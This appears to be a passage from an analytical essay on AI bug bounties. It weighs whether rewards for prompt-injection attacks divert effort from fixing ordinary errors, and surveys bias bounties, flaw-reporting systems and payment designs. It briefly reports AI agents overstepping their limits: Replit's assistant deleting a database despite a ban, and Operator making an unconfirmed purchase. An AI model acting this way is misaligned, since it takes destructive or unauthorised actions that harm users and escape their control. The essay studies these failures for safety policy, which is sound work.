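TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI figures showing that its researchers' documented contributions to Safety and Alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research category. OpenAI attributed the growth to recruitment and to existing employees turning to safety work.

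OpenAI's staff move between subjects, and some of them moved towards safety while the company was expanding its bounties. But OpenAI doesn't say which work they left, how many were new recruits or whether bounties influenced the change. The safety category may include some work on reliability. It also counts contributions rather than hours, and researchers were using many more coding agents by September, so the same people could have produced more in the same time.

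The opening sprint of OpenAI's Defense Factory is a clearer case of security work displacing other work, because it took priority over almost everything else. Some of the staff involved may have put off reliability work. But this was the company's own search, which it could have done without a bounty, and it looked mostly for conventional flaws.

If coding agents can reproduce the attacks in bounty reports and draft the repairs, engineers could have more time to work on reliability failures. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research assignments without human help by October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate for four- to eight-hour assignments rose from 13% to 35%. But OpenAI also found that work the agents appeared to have finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

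### How much money goes to bounties?

Money is the easiest channel to check, because a company can't have spent more on rewards than the number of rewards multiplied by the maximum reward. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 flaws by March 2026. If every one had earned the maximum of $100,000, the total would be about $41 million over three years. OpenAI's chief financial officer said that its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, so that total would be about 0.2% of annualised revenue.

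That is far too high an estimate. OpenAI had already rewarded 209 of the flaws by March 2025, when it raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000, according to Abdullahi. Those 209 could have cost at most $4.2 million, and the next 200 at most $20 million, so the limit falls to about $24 million. (OpenAI offered some temporary bonuses on top of the maximum, so this limit isn't exact.)

An estimate based on typical payments is much lower. Fortune (2023) reported an average of $1,287.50 at the launch, and DIGIT reported $590.95 for early 2026. If the average for all 409 flaws lay between those figures, OpenAI paid between about $240,000 and $530,000 in three years. A few very large awards in other months could raise the total, but it would still be tiny compared with the company's revenue.

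For comparison, OpenAI (2026) measures each researcher's use of coding agents at the prices it charges customers. TechRadar reports that by October the median was $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile was $23,000. At the higher rate, one researcher's usage would equal the likely cost of three years of security bounties in 11 to 23 days. The computing costs OpenAI less than it charges, but even at a fraction of the price, that researcher's usage would reach the same amount within months.

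The November 2026 increase does little to change this. If OpenAI paid the widely reported $172,000 for each of 200 flaws a year, it would spend about $34 million, still under 0.2% of its 2025 revenue.

For a large AI company, bounty payments are therefore too small to divert much money from reliability. They could matter more if they came out of one small team's budget, but OpenAI hasn't published its internal budgets. A smaller firm with $5 million in revenue that paid ten rewards of $5,000 would spend 1% of its revenue, which might otherwise have paid for several months of a tester's time.

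### What do customers and developers conclude?

Outsiders may treat the scope of a company's bounty as a list of the failures it takes responsibility for. A developer who builds a tax product on OpenAI's model can see that OpenAI pays for reports of hijacked agents but not of wrong figures. He might decide that prompt injection is the main danger and spend most of his testing time on it. Or he might conclude that OpenAI has left wrong figures to him, and test for them carefully.

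Companies that build on other firms' models do not all treat the same outputs as problems. Piao and colleagues found that Priceline, a travel company, includes "misleading responses" in its definition of harmful output, while its competitor Skyscanner treats some odd answers as acceptable behaviour for a language model. But Priceline says it will pay for AI problems that somebody can exploit "in a meaningful way", so a report of a wrong fare with no attacker might not earn a bounty from Priceline either.

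Customers could also take a large bounty as evidence that a product is safe in general. A reward of $172,000 attracts press coverage, and few readers will check whether it covers mistakes. Even a critic of the bounties can easily accept the way they divide responsibility. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls for companies to pay for a much wider range of failures, but it treats reliance on a hallucination in a critical situation as simple user error, because the products carry a disclaimer. It does add that competition will push people to use AI where a failure could do serious harm, and that companies ought to prevent such harm whatever the disclaimer says.

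No study seems to have tested how bounties affect what developers test or what customers believe. Researchers could run a fairly cheap experiment with two groups of developers, giving both the same model documentation but including a description of the model's bounty for only one group, then asking both to plan their testing.

### Do companies have reason to reduce errors anyway?

In the two-task model, w_r includes whatever a company gains from a more reliable product. If that gain is large, a bounty for attacks won't distract the company from reliability for long. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people around the world, in which the most frequently mentioned concern about AI was unreliability, including hallucinations and the work of checking for them. A company whose AI made noticeably fewer mistakes than its competitors' could expect to win customers.

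AI companies also lose time to their own agents' errors. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI wants to automate much more of its research, which requires agents that don't need constant checking. This gives it a stronger incentive to reduce errors than any plausible bounty would.

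Companies may also face legal costs. A tribunal in British Columbia confirmed in 2024 that a company remains liable for what its chatbot tells customers, according to an American Bar Association article that Rabanser and colleagues cite. But the liable company will often be a business that uses the chatbot rather than the developer of the model.

These incentives are weaker in some markets. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the code before using it. Customers will pay for an assistant that is right 90% of the time if they can catch the errors. The same assistant might be unusable unattended, so companies that want to sell unattended agents have more reason to improve reliability.

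The incentive is also weak where someone other than the customer suffers the harm. The accountant chose the assistant and pays for it, but her client borrowed money because of the wrong figure. If he never discovers that software wrote the message, the developer may never hear about the mistake. Attacks on users attract publicity and give the company an obvious culprit to stop, while a small error repeated across thousands of clients may go unnoticed. Commercial pressure will therefore be slower to reduce errors that paying customers don't notice.

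### Can one defence prevent both kinds of failure?

Some defences against hijacking also limit the damage from the assistant's own mistakes. Requiring approval before the e-mail assistant sends a file to a new address helps whether a stranger planted the instruction or the assistant picked the wrong recipient itself. In the model, this makes k negative, because work on attacks also improves reliability.

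Such a defence would have helped more in some of the three incidents than in others. The table lists tests that Rabanser and colleagues matched to each incident afterwards. They think systematic testing could have revealed each problem before release, though they did not run the tests on the products. The last column considers approval steps and limited permissions, which are common defences against hijacked agents.

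| Incident | Tests that might have given warning | Would a defence against hijacking have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's assistant deletes a database | Measure how severe the agent's errors are; reword the ban on deletion and see if it holds | Yes, if the agent had no permission to delete live data |
| OpenAI's Operator makes a purchase | Check whether the agent asks for confirmation before spending money | Yes, if software outside the model blocked unconfirmed payments |
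| New York City's chatbot gives illegal advice | Compare the chatbot's confidence with its accuracy; ask the same question repeatedly | Very little, because it only wrote text |

The defences help when an agent takes an action that software can block, but they do little when the harm comes from a false statement that looks like any other. The wrong tax figure falls between these cases. An approval step would let the accountant catch it, but only if she checked the calculation before approving it.

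OpenAI's bounty may cover more failures that involve no attacker than its name suggests. The Effective Altruism Forum post lists agents that exceed their intended permissions, or act without the user's proper understanding or confirmation, among the failures that OpenAI's safety programme rewards. A purchase like the one Operator made might qualify today if a researcher could reproduce it often enough.

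Training a model to resist attacks can also make it more reliable. In τ-bench, a test of ordinary reliability, one of the airline rules forbids the agent from making exceptions for customers who plead, threaten to complain or falsely claim authority. A model that has learned to resist manipulation should break this rule less often and so score better.

But a defence against attacks can also make a product less reliable by refusing customers' legitimate questions. Anthropic's 2025 prototype had this problem. Its later classifiers rarely refuse ordinary requests, so security and reliability no longer conflict much in this case, though fixing the problem took additional engineering.

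Claude Opus 4.5 shows that one model can do fairly well at both resisting attacks and being reliable. It was the most resistant to planted instructions in Gray Swan's 13-model round, and Rabanser and colleagues found that its confidence matched its accuracy unusually well on GAIA. Anthropic may have invested heavily in both, so these results don't show that work on attacks improved the model's reliability.

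### Is there direct evidence of diversion?

No published study has measured whether a bounty for attacks reduced work on reliability at an AI company. The most useful evidence would be a record of the hours staff spent on each kind of failure before and after a bounty changed, but no company seems to have released one. Companies also don't publish how many reliability faults they fix, so outsiders can't compare that number with the number of rewarded attacks.

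Counts of academic papers don't supply the missing evidence. Piao and colleagues looked only at security conferences, so a count like theirs would have missed the study by Rabanser and colleagues, which appeared at a machine-learning conference. A proper comparison would cover both fields and examine whether the share of papers on reliability fell after rewards for attacks rose. Even if it did, researchers might have changed subjects because of new models or grants.

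The timing is some evidence against diversion as a major cause of slow progress on reliability. The slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found began with models from early 2024. The three companies' dedicated bounties for AI attacks opened later, between August 2024 and March 2026, and the AI rewards that Google paid before then were small. Programmes this small and recent can't explain much of a problem that started before most of them existed, although they could still make it worse in future.

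Comparing companies that pay for attacks with companies that don't would help answer this question, but all three developers in the reliability study pay for attacks. Their models reached similar levels of overall reliability.

The emphasis on accuracy scores probably diverts more effort from reliability than bounties do. Rabanser and colleagues write that benchmarks for agents usually report a single accuracy figure from a single run. A company that wants a better score has reason to help its model solve more tasks, even if the model then solves different ones each time. This is another case of the two-task problem, with accuracy as the measurable task. The rewards for accuracy are much larger than bounties, since customers and investors compare models by their scores. Consistent with this, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The features that improved most, such as calibration,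 may be ones that developers trained for, but Rabanser and colleagues couldn't confirm this because companies keep their training methods secret.

Companies could investigate diversion themselves. The Effective Altruism Forum post recommends that they study whether their AI bounties help at all, since the effect may be negligible. The same study could look for side effects. A company with several similar products could raise the rewards for attacks on half of them, chosen at random, and leave the rest unchanged for six months. It would then compare the two groups by how many hours engineers spent on ordinary errors and how often the products gave wrong answers. If the hours fell only where the rewards had risen, the company would have good evidence of diversion and could estimate k from the size of the fall.

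## Could a bounty pay for errors, bias and other failures without an attacker?

A company worried that bounties divert effort from reliability could also pay outsiders to report ordinary failures. Nearly all current programmes exclude hallucinations, but several organisations have offered prizes for finding bias, which can harm people without any attacker.

### Twitter's image-cropping contest

Twitter used to crop photos automatically with a model that predicted which part of a picture people would look at. In 2020 users complained that the model was racially biased. *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* describes how one user showed it cropping Barack Obama out of a picture that also included a white politician. Twitter tested the model and confirmed that it did not treat everyone fairly, and in May 2021 began to show standard-sized photos uncropped on phones.

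Twitter (2021) then gave anyone with a HackerOne account a week, from 30 July to 6 August, to find harms that its own tests had missed. It supplied the model and the cropping code. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, led the contest with a colleague, according to Tech Brew (2021). Twitter kept the contest separate from its security bounty and warned that it would mark any bias report sent to that bounty as not applicable and close it.

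Entrants had to describe a harm, explain why it mattered and supply code that reproduced it. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025), each type of harm had a set number of points, which four judges multiplied by factors such as severity, likelihood and the number of people affected. Harms from ordinary photos scored more than harms that required a doctored image, so Twitter valued failures without an attacker more highly. Stereotyping scored more than economic loss, so an error like the accountant's wrong tax figure would have started with fewer points.

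In Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, two organisers call this scoring system the hardest part of the project. It had to be concrete enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover harms nobody had anticipated.

The winner, who received $3,500, showed that the model was biased towards faces that were slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned. Other prizewinners found that it rarely picked out white-haired people in a group and was biased towards English over Arabic in memes and towards emojis with lighter skin. The remaining prize went to someone who avoided the cropping by adding a simple border to an image.

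Twitter paid only $7,000, and a member of its ethics team, quoted by Kayser-Bril, said that finding all these biases "would have taken us a year". About 25 of the 30 or so entrants earned nothing, although some of them may also have found a new bias. The results were leads to investigate rather than measurements. Kulynych, the winner, told The Next Web (2021) that there had not been enough time for rigour, but he thought it was better to hear about possible harms early than to wait years for proof.

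The contest had little effect on the product because Twitter was already abandoning automatic cropping. The organisers suspected that the model had learned many of its biases from recordings of where people look in pictures, so there was no single line of code to correct. They planned to use the scoring system in Twitter's internal risk assessments. The company has not held another public bias bounty. Kayser-Bril also objected that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm while keeping closed the ones that choose posts and advertisements.

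### Later bias bounties

Kucenko and colleagues searched for other bias bounties in November 2024 and found four, all run by American organisations.

| Host | Task | Prizes | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Find harms in an image-cropping model | $7,000 | No further contests |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Build a model that labels skin tone, perceived gender and age group in synthetic faces | $16,000 | No published results found |
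| US Department of Defense, 2024 | Find bias in a language model's answers | $24,000 | A second contest announced, but no details found |
| Bugcrowd, 2024 | Find bias in clients' language models | Set with each client | A private service for clients |
| Humane Intelligence, 2024 | Three contests, on language-model failures, extremist images and tree planting | About $10,000 each | More contests planned |

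*Source: Kucenko and colleagues.*

All five used time-limited contests, where the organiser doesn't need a rule for what counts as one flaw. It only has to pick the best entries, and it knows the total cost in advance. "Bounty" is a loose name for some of these projects, since the Bias Buccaneers and two of the Humane Intelligence contests mostly paid people to build or plan something.

The Defense Department's contest came closer to a bug hunt. Participants talked to a language model and looked for answers that discriminated against legally protected groups. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won the $9,000 first prize. He found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men.

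Humane Intelligence, a non-profit led by Chowdhury, has already paid people to find hallucinations, on a small scale. Its first contest had separate prizes for harmful factual errors, for bias and for "misdirection", which included hallucinations that could mislead a user. Beginners wrote prompts meant to produce these failures, and staff graded the prompts on how many worked and how varied they were. Advanced entrants built tools to predict how likely a prompt was to cause a failure. Prizes ranged from $800 to $1,500.

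Most of the programmes did not require coding experience, but the winners came mainly from quantitative fields. Some of the people most affected by bias may therefore have been missing. The tree-planting contest, which included a category for essays, also had winners from ecology and economics.

Kucenko and colleagues found that Twitter was the only company to have run a bias bounty on its own AI tool, although the market-research firm Forrester had predicted that many large companies would offer them in 2022. The researchers searched only in English and may have missed some programmes, but a large public one would have been hard to overlook. According to a copy of Humane Intelligence's website that may be out of date, the organisation's last self-hosted bias bounty had a closing date of November 2025, and it plans to move to Zindi, a data-science contest platform.

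### The Algorithmic Justice League's design levers

In January 2022 five researchers at the Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that studies harm from AI, published a report on whether bug bounties could help find such harm. They interviewed people who run bounties and reviewed earlier work, according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022). They call the choices a programme has to make "design levers". The table applies these to Twitter's contest.

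| Lever | Choices | Twitter's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Only organisations that agree to receive reports, or others too | Itself |
| Pay | No money, a bounty, a temporary contract or a salaried job | Prizes |
| Disclosure | Researchers publish after a set delay, publish in coordination with the company, or never publish | Publication after a delay |
| Participation | Open to all or by invitation | Open |
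| Management | The company, a bounty platform or both | Both |
| Duration | Continuous or limited | One week |
| Scope and access | Narrow or wide scope; public product only or additional access | One algorithm, with its code |

*Source: Kucenko and colleagues.*

Access matters more for finding errors than for finding attacks. A researcher using the public version of the accountant's assistant can find a wrong tax figure, but she can't tell how many other customers get one. Additional access would make her report much more useful. Publishing an error is also less dangerous than publishing an attack, because most arithmetic mistakes don't help anyone steal. A company that pays for errors therefore has a weaker case for secrecy than one that pays for jailbreaks.

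A company may not want to hear about some of the harms its product causes. A charity could pay people to test the product without the company's agreement, although the company might close the testers' accounts. Kucenko and colleagues summarise a workshop on bias bounties and queer users. Its participants saw a conflict of interest when companies run their own programmes, and wanted the affected communities to own them instead.

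The Algorithmic Justice League also warns that a company needs a "digestive system" to assess, rank and act on reports. Without one, a new bounty would only produce a longer list of known problems.

### Paying before there is a fix

In 2020, a report by 59 authors recommended bounties for bias and safety problems. Avin, Belfield and colleagues updated it in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021). They note that much of what is known about harm from AI comes from academics and investigative journalists, who have limited access to the systems and often poor relations with the developers. A bounty would give these people and others a formal way to report problems and be paid.

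Kucenko and colleagues explain that the 2020 proposal also allowed for payment when no immediate fix exists. A report can be useful even if the model never improves, which counters OpenAI's reason for excluding problems that it can't fix directly. If someone discovers that the accountant's assistant often gets tax wrong for people who move country mid-year, its maker can warn customers or make the assistant decline such questions long before a better model is ready. The accountant could also check those figures herself.

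But this argument supports paying only for information that changes what somebody does. A report of one more invented fact rarely does that, whereas a report showing where errors cluster or how often they happen might.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests that AI companies should pay for reports of individual hallucinations once these become so rare that internal tests no longer find new cases. The company would then probably learn something new from each report.

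Even a clean internal test could leave many errors to find. Suppose a company asks its model 10,000 typical questions and gets no hallucinations. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, since a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.9997^10,000) of producing none. If users asked 10 million such questions a week, that rate would produce about 3,000 hallucinations a week.

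Bounties can cover errors that involve no attacker, such as wrongful bans from a video game. Rockstar Games said it had found no evidence of wrongly banning anyone for cheating in six years of *Grand Theft Auto Online*, and offered $10,000 to a researcher who could identify an incorrect ban, according to the fan site RockstarINTEL. Rockstar could afford to offer that much because it expected few valid claims, but a company that promised $10,000 for every wrong answer from a chatbot would soon run out of money.

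General-purpose AI models are still far from the point where internal tests find no failures, since agents often fail tasks they have completed before. A company could apply the rule to one task at a time, for example by paying for reports of wrong refund amounts once its own tests stop finding any.

### Errors are cheap to find and hard to count

If a task fails 5% of the time, a tester needs 20 attempts on average to find a failure, and the only skill she needs is recognising a wrong answer. Customers will also find failures by accident. If a product makes 20,000 errors a week on one task and 1% of the affected customers report them, the company receives 200 reports a week. Checking them at 45 minutes each would occupy nearly four full-time people, and most of the reports would describe the same problem.

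Even a small prize can attract many entries. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) offered $5,000 in total and drew 42,329 submissions from 320 participants in a month. Those submissions were attacks on language models, and ordinary errors should be easier to produce. At two minutes per submission, a person would have needed about 1,400 hours to review them all.

Deciding which reports are duplicates would be harder still. A wrong total for a list of expenses and a wrong total for a list of invoices could be two flaws or a single one, poor addition. Retraining might fix one error and leave the other, and each may have several causes. Twitter's organisers noticed that several entrants had reported similar harms. Contest judges can rank such entries, but a standing bounty has to pay one, pay all or divide the money.

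Kulynych pointed out that algorithmic harms often result from design rather than mistakes, as when an algorithm spreads clickbait. The company may not agree that anything has gone wrong. It would have to decide whether to pay for criticism of its own choices, and even an honest reviewer could close the report as expected behaviour.

### A price based on frequency

A company could avoid counting individual errors by paying for a whole class of failure. The researcher would describe a task on which the product often fails and supply some test cases. The company would then measure how often customers encounter the failure, and pay a fixed amount for each failure in a typical week:

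payment = price per failure × weekly sessions × task's share of sessions × failure rate

Suppose the accountant's assistant has 10 million sessions a week and the price is $1. The numbers and the rule are invented.

| Task | Share of sessions | Failure rate | Failures per week | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out tax for someone who moved country mid-year | 0.1% | 30% | 3,000 | $3,000 |
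| Adding up a list of expenses | 4% | 5% | 20,000 | $20,000 |

The tax task has six times the failure rate, but the expenses task produces nearly seven times as many failures. A single example of either doesn't show the failure rate or how many people use the task. If the company paid a flat $500 per example, that would come to about 17 cents per weekly failure for the tax task and 2.5 cents for the expenses task. Testers would also prefer the tax task, because they could find an example in about three attempts instead of 20.

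A striking example makes this worse. A tax error that bankrupts somebody would attract more attention than an expenses total that is $40 too high, even if the first happened once a year and the second thousands of times a week. The company could allow for severity by multiplying the number of failures by their average cost. If each tax error costs $200 and each expenses error $10, the weekly harm is $600,000 for tax and $200,000 for expenses, which reverses the ranking by number of failures. But the company would need the average cost across many errors, and one dramatic case is poor evidence of that.

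Measuring the failure rate also takes work. If the company checks 100 expenses sessions and finds five failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%, so the payment could reasonably be anywhere from $9,000 to $45,000. With 2,000 sessions and 100 failures, the range narrows to about $16,500 to $24,000. At two minutes per session, the larger check would take 67 hours. The company would also need permission to read its customers' sessions.

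The rule is also unfair to small groups. An error that affects half of all sessions in a language used by 0.02% of customers produces only 1,000 failures a week, so reporting it would earn $1,000. The Algorithmic Justice League's researchers made the same objection to Twitter's contest, where harms affecting more people scored higher. They feared that participants would overlook small groups, such as trans people. A company could set aside part of the money for reports of large gaps in failure rates between groups, whatever the groups' size.

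#### How a reporter could game the rule

A researcher could submit only the hardest expense lists she can find, get a failure rate of 60% and claim that it applies to all expense lists. The company can prevent this by testing a random sample of real sessions instead of her lists.

She could also define the class as broadly as possible. If 2% of all sessions contain an error, a report that "the assistant makes mistakes" would cover 200,000 failures a week and earn $200,000. To prevent this, the company could pay only for failures above the product's average rate. The vague report would then earn nothing, while the tax report would earn $2,800 (an excess of 28% across 10,000 sessions) and the expenses report $12,000 (3% across 400,000).

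She could take advantage of this correction by testing a thousand narrow categories, such as expenses lists with exactly 17 items, and reporting the few that happened to fail often. Some of those high failure rates would be flukes, so the company would have to measure each reported category again on new data before paying.

She might create the traffic herself. If she ran 100,000 automated expenses sessions a week, she would add 5,000 failures and, under the original rule, $5,000 to her reward. The company could stop this by counting only sessions from before her report and excluding accounts that look automated, though she could still start running the sessions before she reports.

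Under the original rule, she would gain nothing by splitting the expenses problem into smaller reports, because they would still add up to $20,000. But if the company guaranteed at least $500 per report, she could divide the problem into 400 reports of 50 failures each and collect $200,000. The company would also overpay for overlapping reports from different people unless it paid for each failure only once.

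The company could cheat as well. Only it knows how many people use the system for each task, so it could undercount failures to save money, and the researcher could not check. An independent auditor could verify the count, but the programme would then need samplers, graders and auditors as well as bounty hunters.

### What other methods can do

Some of this work suits other methods better than a bounty. Avin and colleagues say bounties don't shift the burden from developers, who should also invest more in finding problems before release.

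**Shared flaw reports.** A company's bounty usually covers only its own products and the failures it has chosen to pay for. FLARE-AI, a reporting system built by Longpre and colleagues, follows a 2025 proposal in accepting any flaw, including one with no attacker, and it can send a report to several developers at once. The form has only six mandatory fields and begins with questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The accountant's client could answer yes to the first and no to the second, and the form would then skip the questions about attackers.

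FLARE-AI pays nothing, so it relies on people who want the problem fixed. It also can't make a developer respond. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, which helped the designers improve the form. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs.

**Incident databases** record harm that has already happened, even if nobody can reproduce the failure. A wrong tax figure that appeared only once would fail almost any reproducibility threshold, even though the client borrowed money because of it. A database can also show that the same failure has recurred at several companies over many years, but it usually can't show how common the failure is, because nobody records the sessions in which it didn't happen.

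Companies have little reason to share their incidents. Avin and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem. Everyone would learn from shared incidents, but a company that publishes its own may damage its reputation while its competitors stay silent. The researchers suggest letting companies report anonymously through a trusted third party until regulators require disclosure.

**Paid evaluators.** A bounty pays only for failures, so it leaves no record of the successes. An evaluator on a contract gets paid whatever she finds, so she can test a random sample, report the failure rate, whether 5% or 0.1%, and repeat the test after the next update. At $75 an hour, the 67 hours needed to check 2,000 expenses sessions would cost about $5,000, a quarter of what the invented rule would pay for the same class of failure.

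An outside auditor can also examine confidential information and publish only her conclusions. But she can miss problems that nobody thought to test for, and an open call to the public is more useful for finding those. If the company chooses and pays her, she may hesitate to report bad results. Avin and colleagues therefore want auditors to have strong incentives to report accurately, and protection when they raise concerns.

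Kucenko and colleagues summarise a scheme by Globus-Harris and colleagues that pays for improvements to a model. A participant identifies a group of cases on which the model does badly and submits a better model for that group. The organisers test the submission on data the participant hasn't seen. If it passes, an algorithm combines it with the original model in a way that reduces errors both for the group and overall. The reward can depend on how large the group and the improvement are.

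Suppose a model makes mistakes on 12% of loan applications. Self-employed people make up 10% of applicants, and a participant reduces the model's error rate for them from 40% to 15%. This lowers the overall rate by 10% × 25 percentage points, or 2.5 points, to 9.5%. At $10,000 per point, she earns $25,000. The organisers can never owe more than $120,000, because the overall error rate can't fall below zero. A bounty that pays for each wrong answer can't have such a limit.

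The researchers tried the scheme with 83 students in 36 teams. Teams that combined their own analysis with automated searches did better than teams that relied on automation alone, so human judgement seems to have helped. The scheme can't correct for people who are missing from the data altogether, but it can show where the organisers need to collect more data.

Outsiders would find it harder to improve a large commercial chatbot because they can't retrain it, but they could propose changes to the software around it. If a researcher showed that the accountant's assistant should pass every sum to a calculator, its maker could test the change on a random half of sessions and pay her based on how much it reduced the number of wrong totals.
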